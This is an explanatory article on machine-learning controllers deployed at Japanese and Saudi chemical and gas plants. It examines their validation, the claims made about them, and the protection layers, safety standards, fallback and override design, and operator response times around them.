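Yokogawa trained FKDPP on a model of the Yokkaichi butadiene column because restarting the real column 30 times for training would have been impractical. It built the model in a plant simulator from the plant's design information. The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

Engineers then gave the trained controller past operating data and checked whether its commands were stable and how it responded to the problems in that data. They repeated the check with live data and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If its behavior was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it.

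As with the hotel trial in shadow mode, these checks couldn't show how the column would respond to the controller's own commands.

The next stage partly addressed this weakness, because the real column now responded to the learned controller's commands. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant's ordinary control loops and displays. One adjustment every 15 minutes would add up to about 17,500 adjustments over six months.

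But this stage tested only the commands that operators accepted. Direct control would later let commands like the ones they rejected reach the column too. The rejection rate would be very informative, but the companies' accounts don't give it.

A government guideline on the reliability of AI in plants also shaped the checks. The Yokkaichi project is one of seven worked examples in the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. At that stage the system was purely advisory. To avoid risk, it had to limit its output to the equipment's allowable safe range and keep its accuracy above "a certain level", which the summary does not quantify. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists the seven examples among the additions to the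 guideline, along with a clarification of how AI reliability assessment relates to conventional hazard studies, including failure mode and effect analysis.

Yokogawa cites its use of the guideline as a reason to trust the controller. However, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer case study, mentions that a Yokogawa manager and the plant company's head of production engineering had served together on the committee that wrote the guideline. This isn't improper, because people who know plants have to write such guidelines. But the companies used the guideline to assess their own system, so the assessment was far from an independent review.

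### Thirty-five days, then four years

Direct control ran for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. At the old pace, operators would have visited the valves about 3,360 times in those hours. Sakura says that nobody took over from the controller and that the column made no product that failed its quality standard. The companies shipped the product.

One of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from uneasy operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. He says the operators are now comfortable with it.

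After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for nearly a year. This was a better test than the first run because it included summer as well as winter, with outdoor temperatures that differed by about 40 °C. The feed's composition also changed from day to day. The companies said no problems appeared. Yokogawa (2023) announced on March 30 that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the controller.

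The companies report that the controller cut steam consumption and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam that had been used to maintain the liquid level, not all the steam used in the plant. The companies don't describe a test like the one in which Luo and colleagues alternated daily between two controllers, so some of the saving could come from other changes at the plant. An effect of that kind is plausible, though, because the controller was meant to replace steam with waste heat.

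Yokogawa's two accounts of the shutdown don't quite agree. The 2023 announcement lists robustness among the benefits, because "the same AI control model" could remain in use after staff modified the plant. The case study says that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after Yokogawa analyzed data from ENEOS Materials. The new version may have been a small revision. But if engineers had to adjust the model, its success after the shutdown was due partly to their work and partly to its robustness.

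Both accounts describe a model that people revise and then install. An article promoting FKDPP to refiners in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) instead describes it as "constantly learning". If the column's model kept learning, the policy that engineers had tested would gradually turn into a different one. At Yokkaichi, staff were building a new model while the old one ran, and planned to return to the old one if the new one failed, which they can do only because the old model does not change.

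According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. In the case study, staff call its reliability "100%". They say it works within a band of ±5% around the target level, which they would like to narrow to about 2%.

### What the controller could not touch

The controller could move two valves, within limits that engineers had written as rules. The DCS kept controlling the rest of the column through its existing loops. Sakura told the conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Alarms and interlocks, which block or stop an operation when conditions are unsafe, remained active, and so did the plant's separate emergency shutdown equipment.

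Staff watch the column from the control room and can stop the controller and, as one of them put it, go back to normal DCS operation. Most of the column would then run under automatic control, but a person would presumably have to adjust these two valves every 15 minutes, because conventional automation had failed to control them. Google's cooling plants had automatic rules to fall back on. At Yokkaichi, the fallback for the two valves is largely the operator, which works only while someone on shift still knows how to run them.

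### ENEOS and Preferred Networks at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, the group's refining company, has installed a different learned controller in its Kawasaki refinery, developed with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports a first two-day trial on a unit that extracts butadiene. The software monitored 25 factors, such as temperature and product condition, and adjusted 12 valves.

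Continuous operation began in January 2023. ENEOS (2023) says that the system used 363 sensors, monitored 13 factors and adjusted nine valves. That is fewer valves than in the short trial, and the announcement doesn't explain why. Engineers may have excluded the valves that gave the most trouble, or found that the system didn't need to adjust as many.

In January 2024, the partners moved to a crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions such as naphtha and diesel. This is the largest of the Japanese deployments by number of valves. ENEOS (2024) describes 930 sensors, 24 factors and 13 valves that the software adjusts at the same time. The software has to keep the unit stable when the refinery switches crude oils, which changes the mixture entering the column. These switches are planned, but they disturb the unit more than a rain shower does.

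The software works more like MPC than like FKDPP. According to the Liaison Council's summary, it uses supervised regression to learn from past records how present conditions affect later product properties and flows. In one example from the first trial, it predicted that a product measurement would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and adjusted the plant to prevent this.

In the 2021 design, the software sent commands straight to the plant while operators monitored the plant's condition. As at Yokkaichi, the software had to keep its output within a safe range, and interlocks and safety valves stayed in place. Unlike the Yokkaichi example, the design also required the software to report that "this is an unknown field" when plant conditions differed from those in the training data.

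Such a warning can fail if the software mistakes an unfamiliar condition for a familiar one. The design requires only that engineers reduce this error "to a certain level". Neither company has announced how often the warning appears, how often it fails to appear when it should, or what the controller does after a warning.

ENEOS reports, without giving percentages, that the system is more economical and efficient than manual operation on the butadiene unit, and more stable and efficient on the crude unit. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation.

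### Aramco's gas plant

Yokogawa's next large FKDPP project was at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. On October 29, 2025, Yokogawa announced that multiple FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal there (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025).

Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulfide, which is highly poisonous. Plants remove these gases with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind to them, and then heat the solution with steam so that they can use it again. Too little amine or steam leaves some of these gases in the product, while too much wastes energy.

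The companies introduced the agents in three phases, until the agents controlled the core of the process. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa again trained them in a simulator, assessed them and connected them to its own control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply.

*Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electric power, with less manual intervention. These are early figures from the supplier's project, and a detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced them.

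| Unit | Commands allowed | Role of staff | Limits and fallback | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene column, Yokkaichi | Two valves | Monitor; can stop the controller | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks; return to the DCS and manual adjustment | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki | Nine valves | Monitor | Safe output range, unfamiliar-conditions warning and interlocks, in the 2021 design | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
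| Crude distillation, Kawasaki | 13 valves | Monitoring under the general 2021 design | Probably similar to the butadiene unit | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
| Acid gas removal, Fadhili | Direct control of the core process by several agents | Fewer manual interventions | Safety functions of the existing plant | Yokogawa, through Gas Processing News |

### Did AI run a chemical plant?

In the title of its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa claimed that AI had autonomously controlled a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, a world first. The trade press repeated the claim in headlines such as Chemical Processing's *AI Runs Chemical Plant Autonomously For 35 Days* (2022). Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) has a similar headline, but its summary correctly mentions a single distillation column.

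The phrase "chemical plant" is misleading because the controller moved two valves on one column, while ordinary automation handled most of the rest. "Autonomously" is easier to defend because the controller worked for 35 days without anyone entering its commands, though a PID loop can also hold a level that long without help. Yokogawa reserves "autonomous" for AI that finds a control method by itself and can cope, to some extent, with new situations. In that sense, the word describes how the controller got its policy, not how much of the plant it controls.

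The "world first" claim is also doubtful in its broadest form. Kanokogi says a February 2022 survey by his own organization, Yokogawa, found no other AI that directly changed a manipulated variable in a chemical plant. But ENEOS and Preferred Networks had announced their two-day, 12-valve trial in December 2021. Yokogawa may have missed that trial, or may not have counted it because the software adjusted the valves through other controllers.

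The 2023 claim, that Yokkaichi was the first plant to formally adopt reinforcement learning for direct control, is narrower and more defensible. The Kawasaki system was already in continuous use by then, but its 2021 design used supervised regression. The claim rests on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics, but such a search would miss any company that kept its controller private.

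The staff at Yokkaichi want to use FKDPP next in the downstream polymerization plant, where butadiene becomes rubber, and they expect it to be difficult. Polymerization gives off heat, so a learned controller there would be running the kind of reactor that belongs in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart.

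## What stands between a wrong command and a chemical accident?

The Yokkaichi plant kept its alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment in place around the two valves that the learned controller moves. A polymerization reactor would need such safeguards even more. Whether a wrong command wastes some steam or causes an explosion depends on what each safeguard can catch, and on whether the fault behind the command has also disabled one of them.

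### From the valve outward

A hypothetical distillation column holds a flammable liquid and normally runs at 4 bar with its steam valve 45% open. One night, when little liquid is entering the column, a machine-learning controller commands the valve to open to 90%.

Limits on the command apply before the valve moves. If the allowed range is 30% to 60%, the software cuts the command to 60%. If the valve may move only 2 percentage points a minute, it takes seven and a half minutes to reach that opening. These limits stop gross errors and give everyone more time to respond. But a fixed limit doesn't adjust to the feed, and 60% is still too much when so little liquid is entering the column.

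Engineers can make the limit depend on conditions, an approach they sometimes call a safety cage. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes two difficulties with this. A tight cage makes the AI behave like the limiter, so there is little point in having the AI. And a limit based only on present readings is not usually enough for a plant that responds slowly. For example, if the column's hot liquid keeps boiling after the steam valve closes and adds another 0.5 bar, a backup controller must take over before the pressure reaches 5.5 bar to keep it below 6 bar. Control theorists use "barrier functions" to work out such boundaries for many variables at once, but the boundaries' accuracy depends on the accuracy of the plant model.

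The ordinary PID loops respond next. As the pressure rises, one of them sends more cooling water to the condenser. This can compensate for a moderate error indefinitely and hide it, but once the water valve is fully open, the loop can't increase the flow any further.

An alarm sounds at 5 bar. If the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a minute and the safety system trips at 6 bar, the operator has ten minutes to find the cause and close the steam valve. The operator may also recognize a problem that nobody programmed the software to detect. But the alarm often runs on the same control system that sent the bad command, and it will not sound if the pressure sensor reads too low.

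The separate safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off the steam at 6 bar. It responds to the pressure, whatever its cause, so it works equally well against a bad prediction, a stuck control valve and an operator's slip. But it protects only against the dangers engineers specified. If the extra steam drives an impurity into the next vessel, where it reacts, a pressure trip on the column may not help.

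The relief valve opens at 7 bar. A spring holds it shut, so it needs no electricity, software or signal. It can still fail to protect the vessel if it is too small for the flow or if sticky material plugs it. It also moves the danger elsewhere, usually to a flare, which burns the vapor and can be overloaded if several vessels vent at once. IEC (2003), the first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in the process industries (IEC 61511), requires designers to look for such combinations of states that are safe individually but create a new hazard together. These combinations are very close to what Perrow means by a system accident.

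If liquid or vapor escapes anyway, walls around the equipment can contain a spill, water sprays can absorb some gases, and the plant can evacuate its staff and warn the town. None of this prevents the release, and much of it depends on people acting quickly.

### Multiplying the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) turns this sequence into arithmetic. The analyst picks one initiating event and one harmful outcome, estimates how often the event occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each protection layer fails when the plant needs it:

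accidents per year = initiating events per year × p₁ × p₂ × …

If the result is higher than the company's target, the plant needs more protection.

Suppose ordinary pressure control fails dangerously once in ten years, the SIS fails to respond one time in a hundred, and the relief valve also fails one time in a hundred. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years. The calculation leaves out the operator's response because the alarm depends on the control system that failed.

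If a learned controller takes over and makes one dangerous error a year, the accident rate rises tenfold, to 0.0001 a year. Errors that only waste steam don't count, because the SIS never has to respond to them.

The result is much worse if the controller and the SIS read the same pressure sensor. If the line to the sensor plugs and the reading sticks at 3.8 bar, the controller adds steam to bring the pressure back to 4 bar, and keeps adding it because the reading never changes. The SIS gets the same reading and doesn't trip. The only protection left is the relief valve, which responds to the actual pressure.

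| Case | Dangerous control errors a year | SIS fails | Relief valve fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Learned controller, independent SIS | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learned controller, every error also disables the SIS | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row is an extreme case, because most errors would have nothing to do with the sensor. If a fraction b of them also disable the SIS, its effective probability of failure is

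b + (1 − b) × 0.01

With b at 1%, this is about 0.02, so the accident rate doubles. With b at 10%, it is about 0.11, so the SIS cuts accidents by a factor of nine instead of a hundred.

The SIS's independence from the controller can therefore matter more than the controller's accuracy. A controller that makes one dangerous error every ten years leads to about 0.00011 accidents a year if 10% of its errors also disable the SIS. A controller that errs ten times as often leads to 0.0001 if its SIS is fully independent. Shared faults also limit the benefit of a better SIS. If 1% of errors disable it, replacing an SIS that fails one time in a hundred with one that fails one time in a thousand cuts accidents by less than half, compared with 90% if there are no shared faults.

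### When the safety system has to act too often

The figure of one in a hundred for the SIS also depends on how often the plant needs it. An SIS can be broken for months without anyone knowing, because it normally does nothing. Staff find such faults by testing it. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the system every T years, a fault lies hidden for about half the interval on average, so

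probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

One fault in 50 years and a yearly test give 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01.

This works when demands on the SIS are rare, which usually means no more than one a year. Suppose a learned controller makes ten dangerous errors a year. The SIS breaks only 0.02 times a year, so it cannot fail the 0.1 times a year that multiplication gives (10 × 0.01). Instead, a dangerous error follows each hidden fault within about five weeks, usually before a test can find the fault. Nearly every fault in the SIS then leaves the relief valve as the only protection. Testing twice as often would halve the calculated probability of failure but prevent few accidents.

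Engineers rate safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). On IEC's scale for occasional demands, SIL 1 means that a function reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level multiplies that by ten, up to SIL 4. A separate scale for functions in continuous use counts dangerous failures per hour. A system with one dangerous fault in 100 years and a yearly test fails on 0.5% of demands, which meets SIL 2 on the first scale. Its failure rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which meets only SIL 1 on the second. The same equipment can therefore have a different rating depending on how often the controller triggers it.

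IEC requires the specification of a safety instrumented system (SIS) to state the assumed demand rate and the sources of demand. A company that installs a learned controller should therefore recheck that rate, though there may be no record to check it against if the controller is new. More trips also mean more shutdowns and restarts, which IEC requires the hazard assessment to consider alongside normal operation.

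### What IEC 61511 allows a control system to claim

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. The IEC still sells the second edition of IEC 61511, from 2016 with a 2017 amendment, in its set of the standard (IEC, 2026).

Under the first edition, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. The invented figure of once in ten years is therefore close to the best that a company could claim. Even if a learned controller makes only one dangerous error in 1,000 years, engineers must assume about one in 11 years, unless the company builds the control system to the safety standard.

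A control system can also serve as a protection layer, for instance by closing a valve after something else has failed. The IEC requires the risk reduction credited to this layer to be below a factor of 10, and Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, says the limit still applies. Kenexis also says in a podcast that an analyst may count the control system at most twice in one scenario, and that a standby control computer does not count as redundancy. Not counting the standby makes sense for a learned controller, because a standby running the same model on the same readings would probably issue the same bad command.

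A control system that doesn't meet the standard must be separate enough from the SIS not to compromise it. The standard allows the two to share sensors and valves, but if the failure of a shared device could both upset the plant and disable the SIS, engineers must first show that the overall risk is acceptable. ISO 13577, a series of standards for industrial furnaces, is stricter. According to text on nlfnorm.cz, a Czech standards site, it requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of process control.

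Control and safety systems used to be clearly separate because they had different computers, networks and often suppliers. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes three closer arrangements. The systems may exchange data over a simple link, share a network and perhaps an engineer's workstation, or run on the same controller. At the time, shared networks were becoming more common, while shared controllers were still rare. Certified products can keep the two functions apart inside one cabinet, but the association warns that the same people may then design, modify and maintain both. Integration also increases cybersecurity risks.

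One of its reasons for separation is that staff change the control system far more often than the SIS, and separation lets them do so without reassessing the SIS each time. This is especially relevant to machine learning. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling networks every day, a schedule that would be hard to defend on a chemical plant if each new model could affect the safety system.

### Can AI itself perform a safety function?

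So far, AI has controlled the process while the safety instrumented system (SIS) has used conventional logic. The standards give little support for putting AI inside the SIS.

According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1. This restriction may apply only to AI used to predict, correct and control faults. *AI at work* (2021) found a passage in the standard on that use of AI and concludes that the standard does not otherwise address the specifics of AI.

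Part of the difficulty is that the standards assign software a safety integrity level and then prescribe development methods for that level. This works for a program that engineers write from a specification and can check line by line, but a neural network gets its behavior from data. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes replacing the fixed list of methods with an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. That would suit the variety of AI systems better, but assessors would have to rely more on their own judgment, and developers would have more latitude in justifying their choices.

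TR 5469 sets no requirements, but it classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety system. In the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, usage level A covers AI inside a safety system, and level B covers AI used to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety system that can still affect it, such as a technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. Level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on the safety system. A learned controller on a chemical plant therefore seems to belong at level C, unless its owner can show that it has no effect on the SIS.

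The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards can handle class I, class II needs additional methods of testing and design, and no known methods reduce the risk of class III enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to be class II or III. The example scheme also assumes that a level C system learns only during development, while level D allows the system to keep learning in use. Yokkaichi's practice of building a new model while the old one runs fits level C better than the "constantly learning" controller in the article for refiners does.

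Firm requirements are still being drafted. IEC (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508's first part as in development, with voting due to close on November 13, 2026. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft scope from the British standards body, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, the new specification is also meant to cover conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Yokkaichi and Kawasaki use this arrangement. The specification's part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

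The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. AI safety components are high-risk if they help run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Ordinary chemical production isn't on that list, but AI safety components can also be high-risk as parts of products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some pressure equipment.

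An AI system that decides when to trip a plant would clearly perform a safety function. A controller that only saves steam is harder to classify, because the danger from its failure depends on the protection layers around it. An independent safety instrumented system (SIS) would therefore help a company's legal argument as well as its layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

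Following IEC 61508 would not automatically satisfy the AI Act. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that companies could use the standard as supporting evidence, but it was not a "harmonized" European standard, which would have given them a presumption of compliance with EU product law.

### An accident in which every part worked

LOPA begins with a failure, but some accidents happen without one. In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) retell a case from the British safety engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the catalyst entering a chemical reactor and the cooling water to its condenser. Its designers had specified that if it detected any fault in the plant, it should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were.

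The reactor had just received its catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere.

No part had failed, so a more reliable computer would have done the same. The relief valve also worked and would count as a success in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for a burst vessel, but not in one for a toxic release, because the chemicals escaped through it. A safety instrumented system (SIS) that cut off the catalyst or added emergency cooling at high temperature might have prevented the release, whatever the reason for the weak cooling. This is a good argument for putting conventional protection around a learned controller, because its mistakes may also come from software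 working as its designers intended.

Process-safety engineers would reply that a hazard study should find such a case before LOPA begins. In these studies, a team asks what would happen if each flow in the plant were too high, too low or reversed. A study might find the case, but Leveson and Stephanopoulos object that these studies can't find causes beyond what the team already knows. Here, someone would have had to ask what freezing the controls would do in the few minutes after the catalyst went in.

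### Bhopal's safeguards

The Bhopal plant's design included several layers of protection, but none of them worked on the night of the accident. Leveson and Stephanopoulos list a vent scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it, water spouts, refrigeration for the stored chemical, alarms and monitoring instruments.

If each of the six had independently been out of action one day in ten, all six would have been out together one day in a million. But their failures shared a cause. Under financial pressure, the company had cut maintenance, hired less qualified staff and turned off the refrigeration. An audit two years earlier had noted safety devices that did not work, and nobody fixed them. The plant had gradually changed so that LOPA's multiplication was no longer valid, although a diagram of its protection layers would have looked the same as before.

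These failures shared no wire or sensor, so engineers looking only at the equipment could have missed the link between them. Inspections can also miss it. About eight months after Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar accident that released less gas, which was somewhat less toxic. *Accidents, Normal* reports that US safety inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the accident, and afterwards called it an accident waiting to happen.

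IEC 61511, which came out almost two decades after Bhopal, addresses part of this. It requires engineers to assess whether layers could fail together, considering their diversity and physical separation. One of its examples is whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the SIS sensors. When staff find a dangerous fault in a safety system that has no backup, they must put the plant in a safe state or repair the system within the time the safety calculation assumed. Until they do, other measures must provide at least as much protection.

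### Does another safeguard always help?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with US nuclear weapons, objects more generally to adding layers. *Accidents, Normal* credits him with the argument that redundancy may do more harm than good. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the risk they are supposed to reduce.

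Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, describes Sagan's three mechanisms. In a common-mode error, an added part creates a new way for everything to fail together. In social shirking, people do less because they expect others to do the work. In overcompensation, people take greater risks because the system seems safer. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Because the simulation was built from these hypotheses, it can show that the mechanisms are possible, but not how often they occur in a real plant.

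In LOPA's terms, a new layer that fails one time in ten should cut accidents tenfold. Overcompensation cancels that benefit if managers respond by accepting ten times as many dangerous control errors. A company could do this with a learned controller without being reckless, by reasoning that a less thoroughly tested model is acceptable because the SIS will catch its mistakes.

The risk analyst George Apostolakis replied in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) that redundancy as Sagan discusses it has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. Bunn was more sympathetic in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), agreeing that guards aren't like redundant technical components because they affect one another's performance. He thought the same issue arises wherever organizations assign people to safety-critical tasks.

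Bunn's distinction helps with chemical plants. Installing an SIS doesn't change how a relief valve works, but it might make the people who maintain the valve less careful. Sagan's argument therefore applies more to layers that depend on people, such as alarms, inspections and repairs, than to the valve's spring. It is also stronger against adding copies of the same safeguard than against adding different kinds. Two identical sensors on one line can both clog at once, while a sensor and a spring-loaded valve share fewer causes of failure, as long as the same material can't block both.

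Process-safety practice sometimes favors a safer process over more layers of protection. IEC calls for engineers to avoid SIL 4 functions where practicable and to consider changing the process itself to make it safer. Kenexis explains that under the 2016 edition, if a plant relies entirely on instruments to reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, its engineers have to reconsider safer designs, protection without instruments, and common causes of failure. If the plant still needs the instruments, they have to calculate how the control system and the SIS could fail together.

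Kenexis gives the example of a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor in which an uncontrolled reaction could release hydrogen and flammable hydrocarbons. Dangerous upsets may occur at least once in ten years, and only instruments protect against them. Kenexis uses fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. A shared sensor appears in every branch that depends on it, so the calculation doesn't count it as two separate protections.

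This reply addresses shared equipment well, but shared management less well. A fault tree can include a sensor that fails once in 50 years, but it is much harder to estimate how often a company will stop repairing its sensors. The rule about repairing a broken safety system or making the plant safe would have required action at Bhopal, but the managers who had already ignored the audit would have decided whether to act.

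## Do operator override and automatic fallback work when they are needed?

Override and fallback both take control of the plant from a learned controller that has gone wrong. They help only if the person or software that takes over responds correctly to the plant's current condition. An automatic fallback can respond in four ways, none of which is safe in every condition.

| Response | Usually safe when | Dangerous when |
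|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The plant is steady and conditions change slowly | The plant is in the middle of a change, or the last command was the mistake |
| Move to a neutral state, a fixed set of cautious settings | One set of settings suits every condition | The safe setting depends on the stage of the process |
| Return to conventional rules | The rules ran the plant before and their sensors still work | A bad sensor misleads the rules too, or no adequate rules exist |
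| Shut down | Stopping removes the source of danger | The process keeps producing heat, or the equipment keeps something else cool |

Holding a setpoint is much safer than holding a valve, because the PID loop underneath keeps working.

The obvious neutral state for a data center is plenty of cooling, which wastes electricity but protects the computers. In a reactor, extra cooling can be dangerous because cold slows the reaction. Fresh chemicals can then build up unreacted and later react, giving off heat faster than the cooling can remove it. University of Michigan's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021) describes an explosion at a British dye factory in 1996. Staff were feeding an acid into a batch that should have stayed between 30 and 40 °C, as they had done for hundreds of batches. When the batch reached almost 50 °C, they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to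 25 °C and started feeding again. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could not control the temperature.

Conventional rules often read the same sensors as the learned controller, and at Yokkaichi no conventional method had managed to control the two valves.

Shutdown is a suitable fallback for a distillation column because cutting off the steam removes the source of the pressure. A batch reactor still holds its chemicals after the feeds stop, and Margetts (1987) notes that the right emergency shutdown for a batch process depends on the state of the process. In a data center, stopping the chillers would cause the overheating that staff want to prevent. The safe shutdown is to turn off the computers, which a cooling controller normally has no authority to do.

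A fallback can also be faulty. IChemE's *Black boxes and accident investigations*, an October 1981 newsletter by Trevor Kletz, mentions a microprocessor that should have switched off all its output signals whenever a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

### Frozen at the wrong moment

The newsletter also contains Kletz's own account of the batch reactor. Just after the catalyst was added, the computer received a low-oil signal and held the cooling water flow at a low rate.

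Kletz reports that the signal was false and the oil level was normal. Leveson and Stephanopoulos count no component failures in this accident, but something in the oil measurement must have gone wrong. Their main point still holds, because the computer did what its designers intended, and the false gearbox reading would have done little harm if the computer had not responded by keeping the cooling at its current setting. The false signal and the instruction to keep the setting unchanged could also count as the two failures that Perrow requires for a system accident.

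When the alarm sounded, the operators tried to find out why the gearbox was short of oil. The reactor overheated before they discovered that it had plenty. They could presumably have opened the water valve by hand, but the alarm had drawn their attention to the gearbox.

Any of the other three responses might have been better. Continuing the normal program would have been best, because the signal had nothing to do with the reaction. A neutral state with full cooling would probably have prevented the overheating, at some risk of leaving chemicals unreacted. A shutdown would have helped only if it kept the water running, since closing the feeds would not have removed the catalyst already inside.

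Kletz blames blanket instructions that prescribe one response to every fault. He wants engineers to consider each fault separately in every operating mode. A plant with 30 possible faults and six stages per batch would have 180 cases, which a team could work through. Pairs of faults would add another 2,610 cases.

A team had done a hazard study on this plant but missed the problem because its members treated the computer as a "black box" and never asked what it would do in each situation. This failure weakens the argument that a good hazard study would find such cases, though Kletz's remedy is a better study that asks what the computer will do if a flow reverses or a signal disappears. Nobody can read the answer from a specification when the controller is learned, but the fallback around it is usually ordinary software, so the team can establish exactly what the fallback will do.

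### Changing controllers without a jolt

Even a suitable fallback can upset the plant if it takes over abruptly. Suppose a learned controller holds a cooling valve 62% open overnight while the old PID loop runs in the background, disconnected from the valve. The loop's setpoint is slightly lower than the temperature the learned controller maintains, so its integral term adds up the small error until the loop's output reaches 100%. If the loop takes over in the morning, the valve jumps from 62% to fully open. Pressure drops elsewhere in the water circuit, other loops react, and staff have to handle a second disturbance on top of whatever caused the switch.

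Engineers call a handover that avoids this *bumpless transfer*. The usual method is output tracking. While the PID loop is on standby, software keeps resetting its integral term so that the loop's output matches the valve's actual position:

integral term = actual valve position − Kp × e

With Kp = 2 and an error of 0.05, the proportional term is 10 percentage points, so the software sets the integral term to 52. When the loop takes over, its output is 10 + 52 = 62%, and the valve doesn't move. After that the integral term grows from 52, and the valve opens gradually.

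A rate limit smooths jumps that tracking can't remove, such as when the fallback is a list of rules that sets the valve to 80%. At two percentage points a minute, the valve takes nine minutes to move the 18 points to that setting. Neither tracking nor a rate limit works on equipment that is either on or off. A third chiller can't be added gradually, so the software has to start it and let the water flow settle before changing anything else.

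A smooth transfer to the fallback controller is a disadvantage in an emergency. If the learned controller has left a reactor's cooling valve at 10% and the reactor needs 90%, output tracking makes the fallback start at 10%. With a limit of five points a minute, the valve takes 16 minutes to reach 90%. The smooth transfer that Gamble and Gao describe makes sense for a cooling plant that warms slowly. A safety trip on a reactor should skip the tracking and move the valve straight to its safe position.

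### How long does an operator have?

For an override to work, an operator must notice the problem, understand it and act in time. In a runaway reaction, the time to act can run out long before the vessel is in danger of bursting. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that the heat from a reaction can grow exponentially with temperature, while cooling capacity grows only linearly.

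Suppose a reactor loses its cooling and begins to warm by 1 °C a minute, and the reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise. The first 10 °C take about 7.2 minutes, the next 10 °C take 3.6, and the 10 °C after that take 1.8. Suppose also that full cooling can remove only three times the heat the reaction normally gives off. The reaction gives off that much heat at about 16 °C above normal, which it reaches 9.6 minutes after the cooling fails. If an alarm sounds at 10 °C above normal, the operator has about two and a half minutes to restore full cooling before the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

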